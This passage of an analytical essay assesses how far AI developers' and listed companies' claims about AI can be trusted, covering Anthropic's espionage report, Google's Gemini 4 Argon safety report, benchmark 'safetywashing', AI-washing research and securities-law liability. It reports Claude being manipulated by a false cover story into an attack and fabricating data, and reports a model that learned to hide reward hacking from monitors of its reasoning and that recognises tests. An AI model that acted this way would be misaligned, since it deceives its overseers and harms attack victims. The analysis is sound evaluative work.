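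| Signal | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Specific events and numbers | Detection in mid-September 2025, ten days of investigation, roughly 30 targets |
| Denominators, error rates, baselines | "A handful" of successes; no comparison with a human team |
| Embarrassing results | A false cover story was enough to get Claude to take part, and detection came only later |
| Happened or possible | Happened, followed by a warning that less skilled groups could "potentially" do the same |
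| Named actor | Claude and a group it labelled GTG-1002; no victims |
| Stated limits | Anthropic sees only the use of Claude; Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made up data |
| Checkable details | Kinds of hacking tool, but no particular tool and no IoCs |
| Remedy | AI for defence, including Claude; also shared threat information and better safeguards across the industry |

This statement is better than boilerplate on most rows. The admission that the passwords Claude claimed to have didn't work is especially informative, because it makes both the threat and the product look weaker.

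The 80–90% figure is much less solid than it looks because its denominator changes. In the full report it is a share of "tactical operations". In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic made it a share of "the campaign", which presumably includes the work people did to choose the targets and build the framework. The full report also puts the human share at 10–20% of "total effort", which Anthropic estimated from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, without giving a formula. In one of the report's worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. If the low ends of these ranges go together and the high ends go together, the operator's share of the time is only 3–5%. "Effort" must therefore mean something other than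 time, and a reader comparing this attack with a later one would not know what to measure.

Anthropic's shorter post also greatly overstated the attack's speed at first, giving it as "thousands of requests per second". A day later the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a dated note explaining the correction. A company that only wanted to exaggerate the attack would hardly have drawn attention to the mistake.

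Security specialists complained mainly about the lack of checkable details in Anthropic's paper on an AI cyberattack. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant, Kostas T, who said that Anthropic had spent the whole piece on what its AI could do and had given defenders no indicators of compromise (IoCs). He called it "90% Flex 10% Value". In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the researcher Kevin Beaumont said he expected existing detection methods to catch the open-source tools involved. He thought the lack of IoCs suggested that Anthropic did not want to be called out over that.

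The first complaint seems right to me as a judgement of usefulness.

A network administrator whose company was not among the targets could do little with the report. But Anthropic wrote that it had notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners, so the people in most immediate danger may have received details that the public did not. This weakens Beaumont's inference about motive, since a sincere company that had briefed the victims privately might have published the same text.

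Others doubted the claim itself. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The article also raised the questions of what good the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people using older methods would have done better. Anthropic had already partly answered Tentler by describing how the attackers split the work into small jobs and gave the model a cover story. It had no answer to the question about older methods because it had no baseline.

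Events have since gone against the general scepticism. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described the same way of working among spies, criminals and a lone hacktivist. By then, an OpenAI system had hacked another company with no human attacker. None of this confirms the 80–90% figure, but the main warning of 2025 was sound, even though outsiders had little means of checking it.

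The September report also supplies some of what critics had said was lacking. It lists indicators of compromise for several groups, including web domains, an internet address and the names of two app packages for a network of fraudulent dating apps. Anthropic also tried to assess "uplift", meaning how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. It is unclear whether the complaints prompted these changes. The report still has flattering passages, such as the account of how the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards got in the way. But Anthropic also admitted that some attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning had worked.

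### The Gemini 4 Argon report

Google disclosed a mistake of its own. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and a model sometimes learns to get the reward through a shortcut, such as tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. This is called reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can catch some shortcuts by reading it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

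Cheng quotes results from the full safety report showing that the model became less likely to mention its hacks over the course of training. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, which on its own would look like an improvement. But features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

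Most of the eight signals are present. Google described a specific event that had happened, named itself as responsible, and gave rates with starting values. It also had a baseline, a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The remedy, which any developer can adopt for free, is to avoid training a model against the monitors that read its reasoning.

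The admission was less risky than it first appears. The run was small and not part of any production model, so no customer had a reason to cancel, and the result supports a policy that Google already recommended to the rest of the industry. Still, it is hard to see what product the figures could help sell, and other developers can use them directly.

The rest of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more mixed. In one heading, Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which is close to the opposite of promotion when rivals advertise how much of their research AI does. The report also has sections on independent outside testing for biological, cyber and manipulation risks. But thezvi often could not tell what the scores meant, and objected that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon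 always won. The clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Because this weak-baseline trick appears in the same report as an unusually candid experiment, a single honesty rating for the whole report would hide both.

Google has at least become more forthcoming. In 2025 it published the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* cites a governance expert who called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

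### Words with two meanings

A text can do well on all eight signals and still mislead through its vocabulary. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines AI terms that have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. It coined the word *glosslighting* for using such a term in its technical sense while evoking the everyday sense, so that the speaker can retreat to the technical definition if somebody objects. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a researcher may mean the narrow sense and still leave a legislator with the broad one.

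The word "alignment", for example, suggests to the public a harmony between a machine and human values, but developers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match the preferences of the people who rated them. "Reasoning" is another example. The paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, left open whether the model was really reasoning, yet its title says that the technique "elicits reasoning".

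The espionage report relies heavily on the words "autonomous" and "independently". Software is autonomous in the narrow sense if it carries out a series of steps without a person typing each command, and in the everyday sense if it acts on its own initiative. Anthropic wrote that "Claude was directed to independently generate attack payloads", which makes sense only in the narrow sense. A reader can test such a sentence by replacing the term with its narrow definition. This one then says roughly that the hackers set up software that wrote and tried out attack code between approvals. The new wording is less eerie, but a security team should take it just as seriously.

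The substitution can also go too far in the other direction. LaCroix and colleagues describe chain-of-thought "reasoning" as simply an instruction to generate text before an answer. But that text contributes to the model's performance. According to thezvi, Argon can often evade the monitors that read its reasoning, but it then does worse on hard tasks. Calling the reasoning mere text would lead readers to underestimate both the model and the value of monitoring what it writes.

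### Checking what a safety score measures

The word "safety" has two meanings in a benchmark's name. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) checked what such benchmarks measure by comparing how models ranked on them with how the same models ranked on general ability.

If *n* models have no tied ranks and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1)

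A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Five imaginary models rank 1 to 5 on ability. On safety benchmark A, the same models rank 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Two have moved by one place each, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation between the ability and safety rankings is 0.9. A higher score on A is therefore poor evidence of separate safety work. On benchmark B, the models rank 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, so Σ*d*² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. Greater ability would not do much to raise a model's score on B. A strongly negative correlation would mean that models tend to become less safe on that measure as they improve, which can happen with tests of how much a model would help with misuse.

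A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. According to thezvi, Google reported that Argon's hallucination rate had fallen by more than two-thirds, and users benefit from that whatever caused it. A high correlation would make it less clear that Google's safety work caused the fall, but it wouldn't be conclusive. The richest developers may build the most capable models and also spend the most on safety. If so, the two scores would rise together even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

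A further problem is that models released since 2024 increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and thezvi reports that Argon does so much more than its predecessors. If a capable model behaves better when it notices a test, its safety score will rise with its ability while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. A high correlation between ability and safety score would be a reason to distrust the score, but a real improvement that came with ability would produce the same correlation.

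Later projects such as *EvalCards* and *Evaluation Cards* focus on how developers report their results. *Evaluation Cards* could also help to repeat the 2024 analysis, since Reuel and colleagues have collected scores on 635 benchmarks. But when more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. Anyone ranking current models from those figures would first have to find out whether the organisations had run the same test.

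## What studies of annual reports and earnings calls have found

Finding out how common a habit is requires studying many companies, which is easier when they are listed. Every US public company files a Form 10-K, an annual report with the same numbered sections. Many also hold quarterly earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors and take questions from analysts. Researchers can search thousands of these texts by computer and compare them with what the companies did afterward.

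### How many companies list AI as a risk

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched over 30,000 10-Ks from more than 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors, the entries that list what could harm the investment, rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. The share that mentioned AI in the description of their business grew more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI.

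Large companies were well ahead of others in mentioning AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), 55 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI anywhere in their reports for 2019, and 444 did for 2024. By then, most of the discussion had moved from the business description to the risk section. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) cites an analysis finding that nearly three quarters of the S&P 500 listed AI as a material risk by August 2025.

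These entries describe risks to the company, which can differ from risks to other people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read and sorted 444 sentences from 50 companies. The average filing had 11 sentences about legal risks from AI and eight about competition, but only five about harms to society, such as fraud or biased decisions. A company that warns shareholders it may fall behind in AI is describing the risk of having too little of it. No company in the sample mentioned dangerous capabilities, not even Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google tests its models for them.

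About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business. The risk can be real for these companies, since a bank that uses no AI can still lose money to criminals who use it, but some of them may have copied wording that was in fashion.

The researchers describe much of the language as vague, hypothetical or boilerplate. Meta, for example, wrote that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", which any company could say. The largest technology firms also tended to attribute harms to other people's misuse and rarely to their own decisions. Some disclosures were more specific. The consultancy Cognizant wrote that testing AI for accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins.

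The growth from 4% to 43% is well supported, but the judgement that the language is mostly generic is less certain because it comes from reading the 50-company sample. The researchers acknowledge that they had no systematic measure of boilerplate. One could build such a measure by comparing each company's passage with its rivals' passages and with its own from the year before.

### Whether the risk entries tell investors anything

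AI risk factors appear to be more than boilerplate, because turbulent companies publish them more often than calm ones. Cao, Liu and colleagues analysed 10-Ks from 2010 to 2023 in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* and found that disclosure of AI risk predicts higher tail risk (a greater chance of extreme losses). In *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), a summary of the research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they add that companies disclosing more AI risk have more volatile share prices. Option prices, which reflect how far traders expect a share to move, also suggest larger swings for these companies.

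The AI risk entries carry some information, but perhaps only that a company is involved with AI. Companies that disclose using AI also have more volatile shares, and younger companies are more likely to make such disclosures. An investor who reads the risk section might therefore learn only that the firm is young and has bet heavily on a new technology, which she could have learned from the business section. A stricter test would follow the same company before and after it added an AI risk factor, and check whether any later losses were of the kind it named. Cao and colleagues sorted the risks into six types, including regulatory, operational and cybersecurity risks, which researchers could use for this test.

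Companies now also use AI to write about risk. In Esade's *When AI writes risk*, Giulia Redigolo describes a study she and Niccolò Marcarini did of more than 5 million sentences from US risk sections between 2019 and 2024. They estimate that the number of AI-generated sentences rose 38% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. When companies filed them, trading volumes were lower, and prices moved less and took longer to react.

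If the 38% is a rise over an earlier level, the method was already labelling some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed, when few companies had a tool that could have written them. It was probably misclassifying formulaic legal prose. If so, some of the link between "AI-written" and "less specific" comes from the method itself, because it would label generic sentences as AI-written whoever wrote them.

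*More Than Human*, another study of AI-generated text in corporate disclosure, found nearly the opposite. AI-generated language was associated with larger share-price responses to earnings releases and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts, and managers with stronger incentives to mislead the market used less of it. The two findings may be compatible. One speculative explanation is that an account of quarterly profits has to contain definite figures, which clearer prose helps readers find, whereas a risk section can omit figures and may lose its few informative details when AI smooths the prose. It seems clear that polished writing is no longer evidence of care, because a careless company can now produce it with almost no effort.

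### Measuring AI talk and AI walk

Risk disclosures are hard to check because the harm may never happen. Claims about a company's own use of AI are easier to check, since real investment in AI requires spending, some of which outsiders can see. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) compares what executives say about AI ("AI talk") with the AI specialists their companies employ ("AI walk"). The difference between the two is called the talk–walk gap.

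He takes the talk from executives' prepared remarks in earnings calls between 2016 and mid-2024. The vocabulary of AI changes quickly, so he trains a separate language model on each year's calls and has it find the 100 terms that executives use most like the word "AI". Each term gets a similarity score, which is higher the closer its use is to that of "AI". ChatGPT then reads the passages containing these terms, and he discards those that are not about the company's own investment, such as a mention of a supplier's product. The formula is

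AI talk = 100 × Σ(similarity of term × times used) ÷ total words in the remarks

The measure of companies' actual AI work comes from a database of employees' résumés. A job counts as AI-related if its description contains at least one of that year's AI terms.

AI walk = 100 × AI-related jobs this quarter ÷ all jobs with descriptions last quarter

In an invented example, a pump manufacturer's executives speak 6,000 words and say "artificial intelligence" eight times (similarity 0.9) and "machine learning" six times (similarity 0.8). The weighted count is 7.2 + 4.8 = 12, so AI talk is 100 × 12 ÷ 6,000 = 0.2. The company had 4,000 jobs with descriptions last quarter and has 12 AI-related jobs now, so AI walk is 100 × 12 ÷ 4,000 = 0.3. To compare the two, Li converts each into standard deviations from its sample average.

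| | Pump maker | Sample average | Standard deviation | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI talk | 0.200 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 3.7 above |
| AI walk | 0.300 | 0.394 | 1.228 | 0.1 below |

The pump maker's gap is 3.8 standard deviations, but one company's gap in one quarter is a poor basis for an accusation of AI washing because the averages are misleading. Talk was zero in at least 75% of the company-quarters in the sample, so a company that says anything about its AI investment stands far above the average. The average walk is high because a few companies employ a great many specialists, and the pump maker's walk is about seven times the median of 0.04. Tests that follow companies over time are more convincing.

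### What happened after the talk

The sample of 721 firms excludes technology companies, companies with fewer than 100 employees in the database and companies that never mentioned AI. Within this sample, firms that talk more about AI also employ more AI specialists, mainly because large and well-funded companies do more of both. Li removed this effect by comparing each company with its own average, and found that companies that talked about AI more than usual did not hire more AI staff than usual over the following two years.

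In the 2025 version of Li's *AI Washing*, the filter kept only statements about current investment. That weakened the test, because a company that truthfully says it has built an AI team has no particular reason to hire another one. The latest version, presented as a conference poster in January 2026, corrects this by counting only plans for future in-house investment, and past talk still doesn't predict hiring. Li found 246 cases up to mid-2022 in which a company announced such plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. These cases were concentrated in manufacturing.

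Walk predicts later AI patents and how often other inventors cite them, while talk does not. This is some evidence that walk measures real activity, but the test is not very demanding because the people who file AI patents are themselves AI staff.

When talk was one standard deviation higher, a company's shares beat the market by about 0.2% over the three days around the call, but within a year that gain had turned into a loss of 1.9%. Walk had no immediate effect, but one standard deviation more of it was associated with a gain of 9.3% over 12 months.

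The direction of the walk result is more trustworthy than its size. In the 2025 version, the corresponding gains over 270 and 360 days were roughly 25%, so the size depends heavily on how the measures are defined. One standard deviation of walk is 1.2% of a company's workforce, about 29 times what the median company has, and few companies would ever make such a change. A company that expects to grow for other reasons may also hire more AI staff along with other staff.

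Other results give better evidence about motive. Companies talked much more about AI on earnings calls in the week before a sale of new shares, without hiring more AI staff, and investors rewarded this talk roughly seven times as strongly as at other times. The 2025 version also compared chief executives whose personal wealth depends most on the share price with those whose wealth depends least. After ChatGPT's release, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at the first group's companies, while AI hiring hardly differed. Greater use for generative AI at those companies could also explain the gap in talk, but it would probably have led to at least some extra AI hiring.

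Two other studies of earnings calls found a similar pattern in prices. In *AI Salience in Conference Calls*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that share prices rose in the short term and reversed in the long term after calls in which AI was prominent. They also report weaker company performance and more insider selling. *Speculation in the Age of AI* ranks companies by their talk about AI and by their real AI effort, and finds that those with a large gap between the two rankings were overvalued for about three quarters. These studies use the same kind of text from the same boom, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

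### When AI talk did mean something

The evidence on AI talk in annual reports is more favourable. Cao and colleagues found that companies with more AI-skilled employees were more likely to discuss AI in their 10-Ks. The discussion also predicted growth in sales, employment and investment the following year, even after they accounted for the number of AI staff. They conclude that these disclosures are not superficial.

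This conflicts with the earnings-call results less than it seems. Asking which companies disclose AI is similar to comparing companies with each other, and in that comparison Li also found that talk and hiring go together. An investor choosing between two companies can therefore learn something from the fact that only one talks about AI, but she learns much less when a company she already follows starts to talk about it more. The setting may also matter, because executives have more freedom in a call than in a regulated filing.

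In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues sorted by hand the mentions of AI in the business descriptions of companies in the Russell 3000 index from 2005 to 2018. About 60% were "actionable", meaning they set out concrete plans, and the rest were speculative or irrelevant. After a company first published a concrete plan, investors valued it more highly relative to its assets, and its research spending and patent filings increased. Vague mentions had no effect on value. This is the best evidence from company filings that specific wording, one of the signals in the previous section, is associated with real activity.

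The period probably matters too. All of those filings predate the boom in generative AI, and in Li's 2025 version, talk predicted hiring before 2019 but not afterwards. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* found that the number of sentences about AI in earnings calls rose more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release. Spence's condition for an informative signal may explain the change. When investors hardly cared about AI, a company without an AI project gained little by pretending to have one, so mostly companies with real projects brought the subject up. Once a mention could lift the share price, being believed was worth the small effort of making the claim, and companies without real projects began to mention AI too.

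### Text, pictures and investment in China

Companies can be careful in their written reports and exaggerate in their slides, where a search for keywords will miss it. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, tried to cover both. Their sample has about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, excluding financial and software firms, from 2018 to mid-2025. Their measure of talk is

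AI washing risk score = keyword density × (1 + exaggeration)

An AI model that reads both images and text scores exaggeration from 0 to 1. The score is near 0 if a chart contains technical detail that matches the text beside it, such as a measured accuracy, and near 1 if grand claims appear beside a generic picture. On 500 documents, the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with those of human raters. The second factor can at most double the first, so a company with few AI keywords gets a low score however misleading its pictures are.

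The measure of action combines the quality of a company's patents, its additions to software, data and similar assets, and the share of its pay that goes to research staff. This is broader than counting AI jobs, but much of it isn't specific to AI, so a drug company with excellent chemists could score well.

The results resemble the American ones. When Wen and Guo compared each company with itself over time, talk about AI did not predict action, and among companies that struggled to raise money, more talk preceded slightly less investment. An increase of one standard deviation in talk was associated with a share-price gain of about 1.3% in the week around an earnings announcement. The gain disappeared over 180 days, and the shares of companies that talked a lot but invested little fell sharply. The paper is inconsistent about the timing, since its conclusion places the fall at six to 12 months.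 Long-term institutional investors sold these companies' shares, while short-term ones bought them.

The paper classifies 12.4% of company-quarters as AI washing and takes this as a sign of how common the practice is, but the figure reflects the paper's thresholds more than it does prevalence. A company gets the label if its talk about AI is in the top 30% for its industry and its investment over the next year is in the bottom half. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15% of company-quarters (30% × 50%) would qualify by chance. The observed 12.4% therefore doesn't suggest that high talk and low investment occur together unusually often, and it doesn't show how many companies set out to mislead.

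A second problem, which also affects the American paper's 2025 version, is that the labels depend partly on what a company did in the year after it spoke. Suppose a company sincerely plans an AI project, then loses its largest customer, cancels the project and sees its share price fall. In the data, it looks just like a company that made an empty claim and was later punished by investors. Some of the losses that followed "washing" are therefore probably ordinary bad luck. Checking whether the labelled companies had also cut unrelated projects would help test this.

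Their most persuasive evidence of a habit is that companies that now talk a lot about AI but invest little in it were also unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, and no related business followed then either. A pattern repeated across three technologies is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single cancelled project.

### Detectors and how to get past them

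The same two researchers have built an automatic detector, described in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026). The detector splits a company's documents into claims, about 14 per quarter on average. For each claim, it retrieves the five most relevant images or video clips and estimates whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. It then compares the claims with 68 figures on patents, job advertisements, research spending and computing equipment, and produces a risk score from 0 to 100.

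In one case, a manufacturer reported that AI had taken over finding defects on all 12 of its production lines, but its own demonstration video showed a human inspector checking the parts the system had flagged. The company had not applied for any AI patents in two years or advertised any AI jobs, and the detector scored it 87.3. A software company that made similar claims scored 12.1 because it had published detailed diagrams, and its patent applications and job advertisements matched its claims.

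On filings from 2024 and 2025, 89% of the companies that the detector flagged had the researchers' label for washing, and it flagged 87% of all the companies with that label. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.882, compared with 0.657 for a detector that reads only text. A version of the talk–walk gap scored 0.667, but it used patents and research spending instead of résumés, so this was not a fair test of the original method. The margins in the paper's abstract don't match its table of results.

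The main weakness is in the labels. Wen and Guo selected companies with a lot of AI disclosure and little measured AI investment as candidates for the washing label, and experts then reviewed a sample. The detector uses much the same investment data as an input, so it is partly reproducing the rule that produced the labels. Without those inputs, its score fell to 0.818. A better test used 1,247 company-quarters in which the Chinese securities regulator had confirmed a violation. The detector flagged 89% of them.

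Even with a detector this accurate, a large share of the flags would be false if washing were rare. If 124 of every 1,000 filings carry the label, as in the full data set, the detector flags about 122 filings and is wrong about 13 of them. If only 14 of every 1,000 filings were exaggerated, the same error rates would produce about 27 flags, of which 15 would be false. The researchers recommend using the scores only to decide which cases a person should examine first.

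The researchers examined 400 of the errors and found that 41% of the false alarms involved young companies with ambitious plans but few results so far. Such companies may be sincere. The most common kind of miss, at 38% of misses, was a company that had coordinated its diagrams and videos with its text, so that they were consistent with each other but not with the facts.

Companies will get better at evading detectors if regulators or investors start to use them. A company can have a chatbot rewrite a report until it passes, at almost no cost. It can also file worthless patents or advertise jobs it does not mean to fill. Wen and Guo try to counter this by checking how often others cite a patent and how specific the skills in a job advertisement are, which are harder to fake. They also propose adding electricity records, which would be harder still. They concede that no fixed detector will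 keep working indefinitely against a determined company.

Job data have weaknesses even when nobody is trying to cheat. A hospital that subscribes to an AI transcription service may change its work substantially without hiring any AI specialists. Employees also write their own résumés and can add fashionable terms. Because Li looks for the same terms in calls and job descriptions, a term's popularity could raise both measures. As a check, he also measured hiring using only employees listed as inventors on AI patents. More talk about AI on calls was followed by slightly less hiring of these people, so résumé inflation at least does not explain his main result.

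### What a talk–walk measure for safety would need

None of these results apply directly to frontier developers. Li excluded technology companies because he wanted to study firms that use AI rather than sell it. OpenAI clearly employs AI specialists, but its claims about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work are open to doubt. Checking those claims would require different measures of both what a company says and what it does.

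Counting safety words would not be enough to measure what companies say about safety, because a warning such as "our model could help attackers" and a reassurance such as "this is our safest model yet" would both raise the count. A useful measure would pair each kind of statement with the action that ought to follow. A company that believes its own warning should take precautions, such as delaying a release or restricting who can use the model, and a company that promises a safeguard should deliver it.

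The obvious first measure of what a company does about safety is the share of its staff who work on it, estimated from the same résumé databases. But job titles are a weak guide. A researcher who trains a model to follow instructions may work in a team called "alignment" and mostly improve the product. Ren and colleagues found the same problem in safety benchmarks. A company could also raise its score just by renaming a team. The share of computing power spent on safety would be harder to inflate, provided someone outside the company could check it.

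The choice of denominator can reverse the result. Suppose a developer grows from 2,000 to 4,000 employees while its safety staff grows from 100 to 150. The company could accurately report a 50% increase in safety staff, even though their share of all employees fell from 5% to 3.75%. Which figure matters depends on whether safety work grows with the number of products or stays roughly the same for each new model, so a fair measure would report both.

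Researchers would also need to test the measure against other data, as the AI-jobs measure was tested against patents. Incident counts are a poor choice because a company that looks harder for problems will find and report more of them. A better choice is how often each new model's filter misses a harmful request, as measured by the same outside tester. The researchers would then have to check that the results did not simply improve with the model's general ability.

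There are also too few frontier developers for the usual statistics. The American study had 20,135 company-quarters, while five developers followed for three years would give 60. With so few, following individual promises makes more sense. A researcher could list every dated, checkable commitment a developer makes, such as publishing a test result before a release, and record whether the company kept it, kept it late, rewrote it or dropped it. Twelve promises kept out of 20 would be easier to interpret than a gap of 3.8 standard deviations. A developer could still improve its record by promising only what it had already planned to do, so the list should also note what the developer gave up to keep each promise.

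## Risk statements made to investors under legal liability

Grossman's argument that silence implies bad news depends on a penalty for lying. For most of what AI companies publish about safety, that penalty is weak or uncertain. But a company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its risks in a document that investors can sue over, and Anthropic published one in October 2026. How much the threat of lawsuits adds to the value of its warnings depends on what the law punishes.

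### From a listed risk to a lawsuit

A company offering shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement with the SEC. SEC rules require the prospectus, the main part of this statement, to include a section on the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. The rules discourage listing risks that could apply to any company, and if the section runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

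A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court told judges in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh probability against magnitude for events that may never happen. A 2% chance of losing half the company's value is an expected loss of 1%, which could well matter to a buyer. Human extinction gets no extra weight in this calculation, because a shareholder can't lose more than she invested. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, makes the same point by noting that Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically if AI kills everyone.

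Warnings of disaster in a prospectus tend to end with the company's finances because the rules concern harm to the investment. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The company then explained that this could adversely affect its business.

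Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained a false statement of a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company itself can't. Suppose an investor pays $80 for a share, an undisclosed defect comes to light, and she sells at $50. She can claim up to $30, less any part of the fall that the company can show had another cause. If buyers of 100 million shares did the same, the claims could reach $3 billion.

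Other public statements, including an executive's essay, can lead to a fraud claim under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, but the investor has to show that the speaker deceived her knowingly or recklessly. An honest mistake in an essay is therefore far less dangerous to the company than the same mistake in a prospectus.

The law also restricts what a company says outside the prospectus while it prepares to sell shares. Anthropic cited these "quiet period" rules when it declined to comment for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so its silence towards journalists in those weeks was not evidence of anything.

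### Forecasts, opinions and praise

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. It protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a wrong forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and included meaningful cautionary language, which means naming the important factors that could change the result. It also protects the company if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. A listed AI company could predict that its new filter will stop 99% of attacks next year, warn that attackers may switch to a particular technique the filter handles badly, and owe investors nothing if the filter stops only 80%.

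Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A company making the same prediction in an IPO prospectus has to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". In a leading case, the owners of the Trump Taj Mahal casino had written in a bond prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. Bondholders sued when it ran into trouble. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1993 because the owners had included specific warnings with the forecast, for example that the casino had no operating history. A blanket warning that the investment was risky would not have been enough. Under either doctrine, a company gains by writing more warnings, but only if they fit its own business.

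The law partly protects statements of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion. If a developer writes "we believe our model is safe to release" without ever having tested the model, investors may have a claim, since they would assume the developer had tested it.

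Courts also dismiss claims over *puffery*, which is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued after the company's chief executive resigned over violations of the code of ethics it had promoted. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against them because such a code expresses aspirations, which cannot be objectively false. Courts may well treat general safety pledges the same way. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic also wrote there that it could not assure investors it would achieve this purpose. Readers can apply the judges' test too, because they usually can't base plans on a statement that is too vague to sue over.

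### Risks that have already happened

A warning can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The Ninth Circuit developed this rule in two cases about personal data.

In March 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would bring immediate interest from regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, had already told investors in its annual report that data security problems could harm its reputation and business. In its next two quarterly reports, it wrote that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's share price fell. Investors sued, and Alphabet argued that it had fixed the flaw before it filed the reports. In 2021 the court held that investors could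 still have a claim, because Alphabet had described only risks that might arise, without indicating that one already had.

The Facebook case went further. In its annual report for 2016, the company warned that outsiders might improperly obtain or misuse its users' data, and that this could damage its business. Shareholders said Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook replied that the warning was accurate because the damage to its business had not yet happened. One of the three judges largely agreed, but the majority held in 2023 that presenting the misuse as hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

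Both rulings decided only whether the complaints could go forward, so neither settled the facts. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 case about food safety at the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors warn of future harm and are not meant to tell investors about present harm. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so its lawyers had to plan for the Ninth Circuit's rule.

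Companies could comply with the Ninth Circuit's rule simply by writing that something has happened and may happen again. This wording is of limited help to readers because it could describe either one odd laboratory result or a dozen break-ins. The rule makes statements about past events more trustworthy, but it doesn't necessarily lead companies to disclose when the events happened or how many there were.

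### Ninety-three pages of risk

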